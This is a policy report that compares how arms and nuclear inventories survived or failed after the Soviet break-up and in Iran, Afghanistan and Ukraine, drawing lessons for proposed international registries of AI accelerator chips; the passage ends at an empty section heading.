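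Two lesser-known clauses of the *Agreement on the Principles and Procedures for the Implementation of the Treaty* (1992) kept the Soviet count usable. The successor states confirmed that the data the Soviet Union had handed over at signature, including technical data and photographs, remained in force. They also promised that during the treaty's first 120 days they would together accept at least as many inspections as the Soviet Union would have.

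The treaty's members agreed in Oslo that June that the successors' duties to destroy equipment would add up to the Soviet duty. Anyone with the lists could check this, because each state's duty followed from two numbers:

duty to destroy = holdings − quota

The Soviet Union had to dispose of 7,575 tanks to meet a ceiling of 13,150, which implies a declared stock of 20,725. If its successors reported all of those tanks, the reductions they owed had to total at least 7,575, so a lower total meant that tanks had dropped out of the declarations. A higher total could be innocent, because a state below its quota has nothing to destroy but cannot pass its spare allowance to a neighbour without agreement.

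The successors' first figures, in December 1992, failed the test:

| Equipment | Soviet duty to destroy | Successors' combined duty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 7,575 | 5,786 | −1,789 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 9,890 | 9,071 | −819 |
| Artillery | 763 | 831 | +68 |
| Combat aircraft | 1,461 | 1,862 | +401 |
| Attack helicopters | 0 | 115 | +115 |

Most of the shortfall came from the wars in the Caucasus and Moldova. Armed groups outside any government's control had taken some of the equipment, and fighting had destroyed more. The departing Russian army had left behind hundreds of tanks, vehicles and guns that were fit only for scrap. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Russia listed this equipment as transferred to Armenia, but Armenia did not list it as received, and the treaty's consultative group could not resolve the difference. Azerbaijan refused to account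 for wrecks and said it could not report its losses in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh. The treaty made no allowance for tanks destroyed in battle, so neither country could record them truthfully.

By November 1994 the tank shortfall had fallen to 539, but the one for armoured vehicles had grown to 1,394. The missing equipment may be undeclared rather than lost. For example, a state that held 400 tanks but declared only its quota of 220 would lower the declared total by 180. The test shows that declarations are incomplete, and comparing the successor states' lists shows roughly where, but confirming what is there still requires physical inspection.

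Successors can also accept a treaty and then read it more narrowly. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American inspectors complained during the first inspections in 1992 that Russian escorts were using a new definition of a declared site that reduced what the inspectors could see.

### Equipment that nobody controlled

The treaty's members came to call the equipment that no government would accept responsibility for "unaccounted for and uncontrolled". The Jamestown Foundation's *Gudauta Base and Unaccounted-For Treaty-Limited Equipment* connects this equipment with four separatist conflicts: Transnistria in Moldova, Abkhazia and South Ossetia in Georgia, and Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-held region of Azerbaijan. The U.S. government (2011) thought Nagorno-Karabakh explained a large portion of it, but the issue was still unresolved nearly twenty years after the Tashkent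 agreement.

The category let members keep inspecting everywhere else without first deciding who was to blame. Governments could also assign excess equipment to it. USC Dornsife (2020) noted that Armenia's declared totals were mostly within its limits but left out the equipment used by Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh.

Pressure to comply with the treaty may have led Azerbaijan to replace an accurate declaration with a false one. An article in Russia in Global Affairs alleges that after the fighting stopped, Azerbaijan declared far more tanks, vehicles and guns than its quotas allowed, apparently because its diplomats did not know better, and later declared the permitted numbers without reducing its stock. The allegation should be treated with some caution because the author is Russian and wrote it while Russia was itself at odds with other members over the treaty, but the US State Department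 has also complained of inconsistencies in Azerbaijan's reports.

Outside the conflict zones, the divided inventory worked quite well. SIPRI estimates that the treaty's members scrapped or converted some 50,000 items between 1992 and 1995. They then made a second full check. In the 120 days from 17 November 1995, NATO teams carried out 246 inspections of the former eastern side, one fewer than the maximum, according to the Federation of American Scientists. US-led teams made 38 of these and recorded 11 points for the consultative group to resolve. The second check gave the members a new baseline, although it covered only the places that states had declared and inspectors could safely reach.

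Even two functioning governments could leave a treaty duty unfulfilled when they had not agreed who owned the equipment. The Tashkent negotiators could not divide the Black Sea Fleet, whose coastal and marine units had 225 tanks. Russia and Ukraine then made and abandoned several agreements about the fleet. The tanks were not lost, but their ownership remained unsettled for years, and in the meantime neither country destroyed any of the fleet's treaty equipment.

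### Missiles in fixed silos

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, limited long-range missiles, their launchers and heavy bombers. When the Soviet Union broke up five months later, the Soviet arms it covered were spread across Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Budjeryn (2022) counts about 29,000 Soviet nuclear weapons in the four countries, 10,000 of them on more than 1,000 strategic missiles and bombers. In the Lisbon Protocol of 23 May 1992, all four states accepted the Soviet Union's obligations under the treaty, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also committed to giving up all nuclear weapons (Atomic Archive, *Lisbon Protocol*, 1992).

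The main items were few, large and hard to move. Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles, most of them in silos that American satellites had watched for years. To hide one, it would have had to lift a missile weighing about a hundred tonnes out of the ground. The warhead totals came from the missile counts. Ukraine's 130 SS-19 missiles carried six warheads each and its 46 SS-24s carried ten, so

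130 × 6 + 46 × 10 = 1,240

which is the number Budjeryn gives for warheads on Ukrainian missiles. Foreign inspectors could verify the silos, but for warheads in storage or on their way to Russia, outsiders depended largely on Russian records.

Those records were reliable enough because custody had not been divided. Kazakhstan had about 1,410 strategic warheads on its territory, more than China or Britain, but it did not control them, according to a US embassy cable of February 1992 (summarized by the National Security Archive, 2014). Units that answered to Moscow guarded the weapons before and after the break-up, so the officers who had signed for a warhead in 1990 could usually still find it in 1992. The last strategic weapons left Kazakhstan in April 1995, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*. Belarus and Kazakhstan had met their START obligations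 by the end of 1996.

Ukraine hesitated to give up its weapons, and START came into force only on 5 December 1994, according to Ivanova (2026), more than two and a half years after the signing in Lisbon. The delay did little harm to the count because the silos stayed in place.

START also had an easier end point than the treaty on conventional forces. Three of the four successors were to have no long-range missiles, so they did not need to divide an allowance, and any missile found there later would be a violation. States that lawfully keep accelerators would be more like Ukraine, which was allowed 4,080 tanks, and inspectors would have to keep distinguishing permitted chips from excess ones indefinitely.

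### The SS-23s that were not on the list

The Soviet Union's declaration under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 missed weapons held by its allies. The treaty required the Soviet Union and the United States to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the Soviet list included the truck-mounted SS-23. Around 1990, as communist rule ended, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have SS-23s too. The Soviet government said it had transferred them before it signed the treaty.

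If so, the Soviet list may have been correct for Soviet missiles, yet it left the Americans misinformed about how many SS-23s were in eastern Europe. Only the two superpowers were parties to the treaty. US inspectors could visit listed Soviet bases in allied countries but had no right to search the allies' own armies. According to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, these countries destroyed their short-range missiles voluntarily between 1991 and 2002, without the treaty's inspectors.

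Inspecting the declared missiles would not have exposed the transfer, because the transferred missiles had left the stock before the baseline. An agreement on accelerators could have the same gap if it required states to declare only what they held on the first day. A government could ship its newest chips to a friendly non-member the month before and still make an accurate declaration. Requiring states to declare all transfers from the previous two or three years as well would close much of the gap, particularly if the manufacturer's delivery records could confirm them.

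### Uranium on paper

Soviet nuclear plants kept written records of the material that came in and went out, but they rarely measured what was in storage. The Moscow Times' *Experts* (1994) cites Russia's nuclear regulator as reporting that the Soviet Union had last inventoried its nuclear material in the 1970s and that Russia still had no state accounting system. John Large, a British nuclear consultant, added that components rejected by weapons plants for not meeting specifications had piled up at or near the factories.

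These accounts were poor at detecting gradual theft. *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002) describes how an employee of a research centre in Podolsk, near Moscow, took about 1.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent over five months in 1992. Police caught him at a railway station during an unrelated investigation. The paper lists nine more cases of theft or smuggling of weapons-usable material by mid-1995. In most of them, an employee acted alone because he needed money. Potter and Sokova warn that the known cases are probably unrepresentative, since competent thieves would be less likely to get caught.

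Kazakhstan's largest surprise was uranium it found by checking its own stores. The Ulba plant, in the closed city of Ust-Kamenogorsk, had made fuel for a class of Soviet submarine, and the leftover uranium stayed in a warehouse after the project ended. Because the city was closed, even local officials had not known about the uranium. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Kazakh authorities discovered it in 1992 while working out what the Soviet government had left them. Russia's nuclear ministry later said it had known of the uranium since the Soviet collapse. If that is true, the ministry knowingly left enough material for more than 20 bombs in another country, secured by what one American official described as a large padlock.

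In 1993 the plant's director offered to sell the uranium to Andy Weber, a diplomat at the US embassy, and said there were 600 kilograms of it (RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*). Weber and an American engineer took samples in March 1994. That October, in an operation code-named Project Sapphire, a team of 31 Americans arrived to pack the material and fly it to the United States. They found it in 1,032 containers, as metal, pellets, fuel rods, contaminated graphite and factory waste. The team worked twelve-hour days, six days a week, for four weeks to repack it into 448 drums.

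The team removed more uranium than the plant's declared inventory listed, according to Transitions' *The Changing Nuclear Threat*. Accounts of the total disagree. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Project Sapphire After Action Report* gives about 600 kilograms of uranium-235 in 2,200 kilograms of mixed material. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* gives 581 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which at 90 per cent would contain about 523 kilograms of uranium-235. The first figure is probably loosely worded, but taken literally, the two accounts differ by about 77 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for three bombs by the IAEA's reckoning.

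A physics institute at Sukhumi, on the Black Sea coast, listed up to 2 kilograms of 90 per cent enriched uranium in its 1992 inventory. Then Abkhazia fought to separate from Georgia, and the scientists fled. Russian inspectors did not get back in until December 1997, when they found the institute abandoned and the uranium gone. IAEA inspectors who visited in 2001 found none either. Even the size of the theft is uncertain. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, puts the loss at between half a kilogram and 2 kilograms.

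By 2007 Georgia had still not reported the loss to the IAEA (Sokova, Potter and Chuen, 2007, *Uranium Smuggling Case*). Georgia had the legal duty to report but did not control the building, which was held by Abkhaz authorities that the agency's members did not recognise as a government. Smugglers have since been caught in Georgia with highly enriched uranium, but nobody has publicly matched any of it to Sukhumi. The old inventory proved that material was missing but was little help in finding it.

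### Building the first real baseline

The United States paid for much of the repair. The former Soviet Union held an estimated 165 to 200 tonnes of plutonium and 1,200 to 1,300 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A US NGO Perspective on US–Russian cooperation*. The uranium estimate has a range of 100 tonnes, enough for 4,000 bombs at 25 kilograms each.

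At Ulba, the American-funded equipment included scales, instruments for measuring enrichment, barcodes and inventory software. Such basic purchases show that there had been little earlier accounting to restore. The plants needed a first measured inventory, which would not include anything already stolen.

Better records can also produce more alarms. In 2001 a Russian regulator disclosed that a nuclear site had received a shipment whose amount did not match the sender's document. The site would have missed the discrepancy if it had copied the sender's figure into its own books. Potter and Sokova give three possible explanations: theft in transit, theft at the sending plant with forged papers, or a clerical mistake.

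Accelerators can be counted without weighing or sampling, but a ministry might have only invoices for its chips and no record of which racks they went into. Its successor would then face the same job of establishing an inventory, though on a smaller scale, and could trace chips sold before the first rack-by-rack count only through the manufacturer.

### Why some counts held

The size of the items seems to have mattered less than whether the government controlled the ground where they were kept, as it did in both Ukraine and Kazakhstan. Ukraine and Armenia inherited the same kinds of tank from the same Soviet inventory, under the same agreement. By November 1995 Ukraine had met its quotas for destroying equipment, except for the disputed fleet, while Armenia had declared no obligation to destroy any. In Kazakhstan, uranium in portable containers remained at Ulba for years with hardly any guards.

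Size affected what happened after control was lost. A missing tank usually stayed in the region, where foreign governments could see it on a road or in a parade. The two kilograms of uranium stolen from Sukhumi would fit in a coat pocket, and nobody outside the theft has reported seeing it since. An AI accelerator is closer to the uranium in size, and it is easier to sell.

Central custody helped the missile count most. It would be harder to arrange for chips that belong to many companies, though a cloud provider with sites in several successor states could partly fill that role, since its staff and asset records would stay the same when borders changed. The provider would also have commercial reasons to keep track of its equipment. However, a new government can quickly nationalise a data centre, whereas Kazakhstan could not easily have taken over a missile regiment that answered to Moscow.

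Within five months of the break-up, the Tashkent Agreement and the Lisbon Protocol named the states that would inherit the Soviet Union's treaty duties. Foreign governments had pressed for this because they would not ratify the conventional forces treaty without it. Where no agreement named an owner, as with the Black Sea Fleet and the wrecks in Armenia, the declarations failed even though everyone knew roughly where the equipment was.

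Outside money paid for work that the new states could not afford or did not consider urgent. In November 1992 Senator Richard Lugar told Kazakhstan's president that $100 million to $200 million would be available for destroying silos and missiles, and the United States later paid an undisclosed sum for the Ulba uranium. Nearly all of this money paid for destruction or removal. Paying a state to continue counting equipment it intends to keep has no natural end date, and donors may lose interest while inspections are still needed.

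The successful cases usually had several of these advantages at once, so they cannot show how accurate a count would stay with only one. The Tashkent clauses are still worth copying into a chip agreement before anyone needs them. The agreement could provide that after a break-up the last declaration stays in force, the successors' totals must add up to it, and the number of inspections cannot fall. It should also have an entry, which the 1990 treaty lacked, for chips that are destroyed, broken or behind a front line. Otherwise a government at war might have to give a false figure or none.

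## Iran, Afghanistan and Ukraine: audits and reports after routine checks stopped

A verifier can lose track of an inventory because a new government takes over or because inspectors can no longer reach the items. Iraq went through both within weeks in 2003, so the two effects are hard to separate. In Iran, inspectors lost access while the state survived. Ukraine's government remains in place and cooperates with American officials who count the weapons the United States has sent, but the war makes counting dangerous. In Afghanistan, auditors had found large gaps in the equipment records long before the government fell.

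### A new leader of the same state

Iran's system of government survived the death of its leader in the 2026 war. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, and a strike that day killed Ali Khamenei, the Supreme Leader since 1989. In March the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the leader under the constitution, appointed his son Mojtaba. President Masoud Pezeshkian, who in July 2025 had signed the law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, stayed in office. In June 2026 he signed a short-lived memorandum with President Trump, according to Tabnak, an Iranian news site that published a Persian version of the IAEA's November 2026 report.

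This was a change of leader within the same regime, and it cannot explain the inspectors' difficulties, which began five years earlier.

### Why the centrifuge count cannot be restored

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a thin tube called a rotor. Some designs join several rotor sections with flexible connectors called bellows. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six other countries, the IAEA continuously monitored the equipment that made rotors and bellows to track how many centrifuges Iran could build.

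The United States left the agreement in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to drop its own commitments. It stopped applying the last of them on 23 February 2021. As a stopgap, Iran and the IAEA agreed that the cameras would keep running but the recordings would stay in Iran under seal. If Iran returned to the agreement, inspectors could watch the footage and recover their continuity of knowledge (IAEA, 2022).

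The recordings soon had gaps. In June 2021 an incident at Iran's centrifuge-parts workshop in Karaj damaged some of the monitoring equipment and destroyed data. That summer the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, complained that Iran was preventing his staff from servicing the equipment and replacing its storage media, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021). Iran let the agency install new cameras at Karaj in December, but the IAEA could not rule out that the workshop had made parts in the meantime.

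In June 2022 Iran ordered the removal of all monitoring equipment installed under the 2015 nuclear agreement, including 27 cameras. About 40 other cameras stayed in place because Iran's older safeguards agreement covered them, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said the chance of reconstructing the record was now "very, very small". That September the agency warned that "considerable challenges" would remain even if Iran supplied all its records, as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022).

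In September 2025, Grossi told member states in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that the agency would not be able to restore its continuity of knowledge of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran had made and now held. The same was true of Iran's output and stocks of heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

Additions to Iran's centrifuge inventory are the difficult part to verify, because new centrifuges come from workshops inside Iran and no foreign seller has a record of them. Iran could hand over its production logs, but inspectors would have little independent evidence to check them against. Inspectors could count every centrifuge Iran showed them, but not any rotors it had kept back.

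The uncertainty grows with each month of unobserved production. Suppose analysts think that Iran's workshops can make 100 rotors a month, give or take 20. Over the 53 months from June 2022 to November 2026, their estimate of the total could be off by as much as 1,060 rotors in either direction. At one rotor per centrifuge, that is enough for about six cascades, the linked groups of machines in which Iran enriches uranium.

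After 2022, inspectors could still track some of Iran's centrifuges because they kept visiting the enrichment plants under the older agreement. Just before the strikes of June 2025, they knew of 125 cascades containing more than 20,000 machines. They did not know how many others Iran had made but not installed. Inspectors have not returned to the plants since the strikes, so they also do not know how many of the installed machines the bombs destroyed or how many Iran has since removed.

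The strikes also hit workshops that had made centrifuge parts. Iran had not let inspectors carry out verification there since February 2021, and the IAEA could give no information on Iran's current centrifuge inventory in its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Even before the strikes, Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst, expected a new baseline to be hard to establish. He said it would depend partly on how cooperative Iran was, according to The Star's *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind spots* (2025).

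A country that made its own accelerators could create the same problem. In a country that imported them, only smuggled chips would resemble the unrecorded rotors.

### Uranium that inspectors could weigh again

Inspectors have a good earlier figure for enriched uranium to compare with new measurements. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, when the Israeli strikes began. It had verified 432.9 kilograms of this and estimated the other 8 kilograms from Iran's own information and the plants' past output. If all of it were enriched to 60 per cent, the stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, which the agency reckons is enough for ten bombs.

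If inspectors found the material, they could weigh it, measure its enrichment and compare the result with the old total without knowing where it had been in the meantime. Judging by its wording, the agency has treated the two losses differently for this reason. In September 2025 it reported that it had also lost continuity of knowledge of the uranium, but it called for a remedy and described only the earlier losses as permanent.

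A new measurement might still be inconclusive. The bombing may have burst some containers, and inspectors would struggle to measure uranium scattered in rubble. Iran could also have enriched more uranium since June 2025 to replace material it had moved elsewhere. To rule that out, inspectors would need to know how many working centrifuges Iran has, so the permanent gap in the centrifuge record also makes any future count of the uranium less reliable.

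Accelerators would be easier to recount in this respect, because their serial numbers would expose a substitution.

Inspectors visited the underground enrichment plant at Fordow on 10 June and a pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June, shortly before the war interrupted their work. On 13 June, Iran's foreign minister wrote that the country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. The agency replied that Iran had to declare any transfer. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Iran said it would explain the measures in due time.

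By November 2026 inspectors could not verify where the 440.9 kilograms were, or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. Grossi had said in March that he believed a significant amount of the most enriched material was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. In February the agency saw regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance in satellite images and asked to inspect, but Iran refused. A baseline two or three days old therefore let inspectors know how much uranium to look for, but not where it went.

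### The uninspected plant at Isfahan

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency that it intended to set up another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit the next day but cancelled when the attacks began. They have never seen the plant. In February 2026 the agency asked again and offered to start by examining the design papers in Tehran. Iran replied that the plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks".

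In June 2026 the IAEA still listed the enrichment plant among Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, but acknowledged that it did not know exactly where the plant was. By 13 November it was "increasingly concerned" about the lack of access, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in the Isfahan tunnels, but a senior diplomat said its location and status remained unknown.

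Unlike Fordow and Natanz, which have old baselines, this plant has none, so if Iran eventually reports that the bombs destroyed everything inside, inspectors will have no earlier list to compare with the wreckage.

Earlier notice of new facilities would have helped inspectors in Iran. Under a rule that Iran stopped applying in February 2021, a state must send design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. The older rule normally lets it wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrives. Negotiators of an agreement on accelerators would have to make the same choice about when states must report new data centres. Notice at the planning stage would give inspectors more time to see the building before a crisis.

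### Iran's case against inspection

Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran declared them void on 20 November. After the second war began in February 2026, inspectors returned only to the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. That September, the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In the November report, Grossi wrote that he could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Arab News (2026). His statement reflects missing evidence, and the agency has not found a diversion.

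Iran argues that inspections would help its enemies bomb it. The partisan Iranian outlet ABNA24 makes this argument most clearly in *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting* (2026), saying that the United States has access to the inspectors' information and that nothing guarantees it will not use this to choose new targets. Iran grew more suspicious when the US State Department offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran said the reward could tempt inspectors to gather intelligence for Washington, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026).

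In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the agency, said that Iran had not suspended its obligations but could not perform them under attack. He cited two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, on impossibility of performance and on a fundamental change of circumstances. He also pointed out that the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety.

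Grossi answered that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In a letter of 12 November he told Iran that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information. He was also willing to consider Iran's security concerns and proposed that access resume gradually. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026), delivered in September, relayed the agency's view that nothing technical prevented inspectors from returning.

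Grossi's assurance covers only part of the problem, because the agency also reports its findings to its member states, including the United States. The agency's June 2026 report, since made public, identified the tunnel complex where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium. A state that expects an attack could reasonably worry about such a report even if every inspector was honest and kept their notebooks secret.

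Iran's argument is less convincing for sites whose locations are well known. The June 2025 strikes left 13 declared facilities untouched, including a research reactor in Tehran. The agency repeatedly notified Iran of inspections planned for that reactor in 2026, but its inspectors did not get in. Iran replies that the threat of further attacks applies to the whole country.

When the board met again from 18 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany repeated their call for Iran to admit inspectors to the bombed sites. Iran, China and Russia still wanted attacks and threats to end first, with assurances that neither would recur, according to Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* (2026).

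A government that feared an air strike on its data centres could make the same argument against a chip inspectorate. Sealing the declaration cryptographically would keep the full list of sites private for a while, but inspectors would still learn the location of every site they visited.

### Afghanistan: a poor record before the collapse

The United States checks whether foreign governments still hold the arms it has supplied, a practice called end-use monitoring. Enhanced rules for sensitive items, such as night-vision goggles and shoulder-fired missiles, normally require officials to check serial numbers within 90 days of delivery and once a year after that.

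The Afghan records had been poor for years. In January 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined 242,000 weapons that the United States had bought for Afghan forces. It estimated that the military lacked complete records for 87,000 of them, or 36 per cent. Officials could not supply serial numbers for about 46,000.

Five years later a separate watchdog, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, checked a database of 474,823 weapon serial numbers and found missing or duplicated information in 203,888 entries, or 43 per cent. In December 2020, eight months before the Taliban took Kabul, it reported that the Pentagon was still not doing all the required checks on sensitive equipment. These gaps existed while the Afghan government was an ally and American officials were in the country.

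In 2022 the Pentagon gave Congress an estimate of what Afghan forces had held at the end. CNN obtained the report and published the main figures:

| Equipment given to Afghan forces | Supplied from 2005 to August 2021 | Left in Afghanistan |
|---|---|---|
| All types, by value | $18.6 billion | $7.12 billion |
| Weapons | 427,300 | more than 300,000 |
| Military vehicles | 96,000 | more than 40,000 |
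| Night-vision, surveillance, biometric and positioning devices | 42,000 | nearly all |

Nobody could check these figures by counting the equipment, because the Taliban now held it. The estimate also depended on the kind of records auditors had criticised for more than ten years. A much larger figure of about $85 billion, which circulated widely in 2021, came from confusing the equipment's value with total US spending on Afghan forces, including pay and training.

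The $7.12 billion excludes US forces' own equipment. The Pentagon said it had removed or destroyed nearly all of that before leaving. On the last day of the withdrawal, General Kenneth McKenzie, the US commander for the region, said his troops had disabled up to 70 armoured trucks, 27 Humvees and 73 aircraft at Kabul airport. The Pentagon later reported that 78 disabled aircraft at the airport had been bought for the Afghan government, so most or all of McKenzie's aircraft should probably be counted as Afghan equipment.

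American units could take a final count of their own equipment because they controlled it until they left and could decide what to fly out or destroy. But the Afghan army's rifles were in bases and police posts across the country, many of which surrendered within a few days.

After the takeover, US officials could still trace a weapon's origin by its serial number. In April 2025 the Washington Post reported that the US Army and the Pentagon had confirmed that the United States had supplied Afghan forces with 63 weapons that Pakistani officials later captured and showed to the paper's reporters. These were a selection of captured weapons, so they are little help in estimating how many of the 300,000 had crossed the border. Officials also could not tell from the serial numbers who had carried the weapons.

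The Taliban's own count seems to have been no better. Citing unnamed sources, the BBC reported in the same month that the Taliban had told a UN sanctions committee they could not account for at least half of the military equipment they had captured. The BBC put the captured total at about a million items. Even a complete American ledger from August 2021 would not have shown where the missing items were by 2025, although it would have helped identify those that turned up.

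### Ukraine: overdue checks and missing weapons

Ukraine kept its government after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 and allowed American monitors to inspect weapons, but the monitors could not safely follow missiles to the front. By early November 2022, they had inspected about 10 per cent of the roughly 22,000 weapons that needed enhanced checks, according to the Washington Post.

The Pentagon's inspector general published a fuller audit in January 2024. On 2 June 2023, serial-number inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion of sensitive arms in the monitoring database, or 59 per cent by value. The database covered nearly 40,000 items. The auditors blamed the overdue inventories on staff shortages, travel restrictions, weak data checks, and the lack of any procedure for monitoring in a war zone until December 2022.

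An overdue inventory means only that nobody has recorded the required check by the deadline. The item may still be in a depot, or it may have been fired, destroyed or stolen. A Javelin anti-tank missile that hit a Russian tank in April would remain overdue in June if its unit had not reported using it. The inspector general did not investigate whether anyone had diverted the weapons, and the Pentagon said it had no credible evidence that anyone had. It would be wrong to describe the $1 billion of arms as lost, although the audit could not prove that they were all in Ukrainian hands.

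The records improved during the war. Under the new procedure of December 2022, Ukrainian troops could scan items themselves and send the results to the Americans, who no longer had to see every item in person. By June 2023, inventories were up to date for 41 per cent of the arms by value. The 10 per cent figure for November 2022 was a share of items, so the two cannot be compared directly, but the inspector general also concluded that monitoring had improved since the invasion.

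The weakness of scanning by the recipient is that the people holding the weapons are also reporting on them. It works best when their government wants the count to succeed. Ukraine had a strong reason to cooperate because it depended on further American deliveries, but the Taliban had no such reason.

Some errors arose before the weapons reached Ukraine. The Government Accountability Office found in March 2024 that Pentagon officials sometimes recorded items as delivered while they were still weeks from arriving in transit. A chip ledger that took its delivery dates from a seller's shipping papers would contain the same error.

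### How quickly an old list loses its value

Official deadlines for checks give a first idea of how long a record stays useful. The United States allows up to a year between checks of its sensitive arms. The IAEA is stricter with highly enriched uranium and called its verification in Iran overdue after two and a half months. These deadlines are meant for a state that is working normally, and a collapse can make a list of locations useless in days, as it did in Afghanistan.

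How fast the locations go out of date depends mainly on how often the items move. If a share *m* of them moves each month without being recorded, and each is as likely to move as any other, the share still in its listed place after *t* months is

share still in place = (1 − *m*)^*t*

If 1 per cent of the listed items move each month, 89 per cent of the list is still correct after a year, compared with 54 per cent if 5 per cent move. Accelerators in a working data centre probably move at close to the slower rate, since operators have little reason to move them. Missiles at the front move much faster, and so would accelerators in a city that looters had entered.

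Other entries on the list stay accurate for longer. Serial numbers still identified American rifles in Pakistan almost four years after Kabul fell. The total supplied also stays valid if a foreign seller recorded it, whereas the total number of Iranian rotors became uncertain as soon as inspectors stopped watching the workshops. An old chip list would therefore still help identify stolen accelerators long after it stopped showing where they were.

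More frequent routine counts of accelerators would add little while the racks stayed undisturbed. An extra count at the first sign of a coup or an invasion would be more useful, if inspectors could still get in. They could also ask the operators for a final electronic scan, as American officials did in Ukraine, and store a copy abroad before anyone moved the equipment.

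## Proposals to register advanced chips, tested against a collapse of government

Yonadav Shavit proposed one of the first chip registries in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). He wanted governments to be able to check how companies had trained their models. Chips would save occasional snapshots of a model during training, the company would keep a full record of the run, and inspectors would compare the snapshots on a sample of chips with that record. A company could evade this by training on chips unknown to the inspectors, so Shavit also wanted a directory of who owned each chip, starting from the few factories that make them.

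Later that year, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the problems of verifying an AI agreement would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. He advised governments to build an incomplete system early, with powers to close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

Others have since proposed more detailed designs. Whether an inventory can still be verified after a government falls depends largely on who was filing the declarations, where the record is kept, and who can still use it once the filing stops.

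### A register of new chips and a census of old ones

The United States could start a registry on its own, because American companies design most advanced chips. Before the 2024 US election, Convergence Analysis, an AI policy research group, described how this might work. Vendors would register each high-end chip when it was made, and owners would report every later transfer to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency. Nvidia and AMD then had more than 95 per cent of the market, so only two or three vendors would have to register chips.

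Tracking the chips abroad would be harder. Convergence Analysis found no precedent in US law for requiring two foreign organisations to report a sale between them. The United States could threaten to exclude those that refused from American supply chains, but allies would probably object. The group also thought the bureau had too little money to enforce a registry.

A register of new chips leaves out the large stock already in use, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a census. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and require approval for those above 10^22. Owners would have to report their chips. Police and intelligence agencies would look for unreported chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers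 and surprise inspections.

One objection is that new chips will soon far outnumber old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also think voluntary declarations would fail, since the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

### Sixteen chips

Under the same agreement, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips would count as one group if they were in the same place, worked together, or their servers were linked at a combined speed above 25 gigabits per second. An international technical body would coordinate the tracking, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The United States and China could also verify compliance independently.

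The website of the 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies explains how consolidation would work under a similar draft treaty. Large data centres would stay where they are, under private ownership. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. National authorities would carry this out while international inspectors watched.

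The notes also explain the choice of 16. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 calculations and two years to reach 10^24. The time falls in proportion to the number of chips:

time to reach the ban = 2 years × 16 / number of chips

A thief with 2,000 linked H100s could therefore pass the limit in about six days. This suggests that even a small number of missing chips matters. The smallest group that would break the rule is 17 chips. To have a 95 per cent chance of noticing that 17 were missing from a stock of 100,000, inspectors would have to check about 16,000.

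The proponents think intelligence services could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about those with 1,000, and consider clusters below 100 quite difficult to find. One option in the notes is to declare sites in stages, with those above 100,000 declared within 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. This would suit the inspectors' capacity, but it would give states more time to hide chips. If a government fell partway through, its declaration would cover only its largest sites.

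### Asking for chips back

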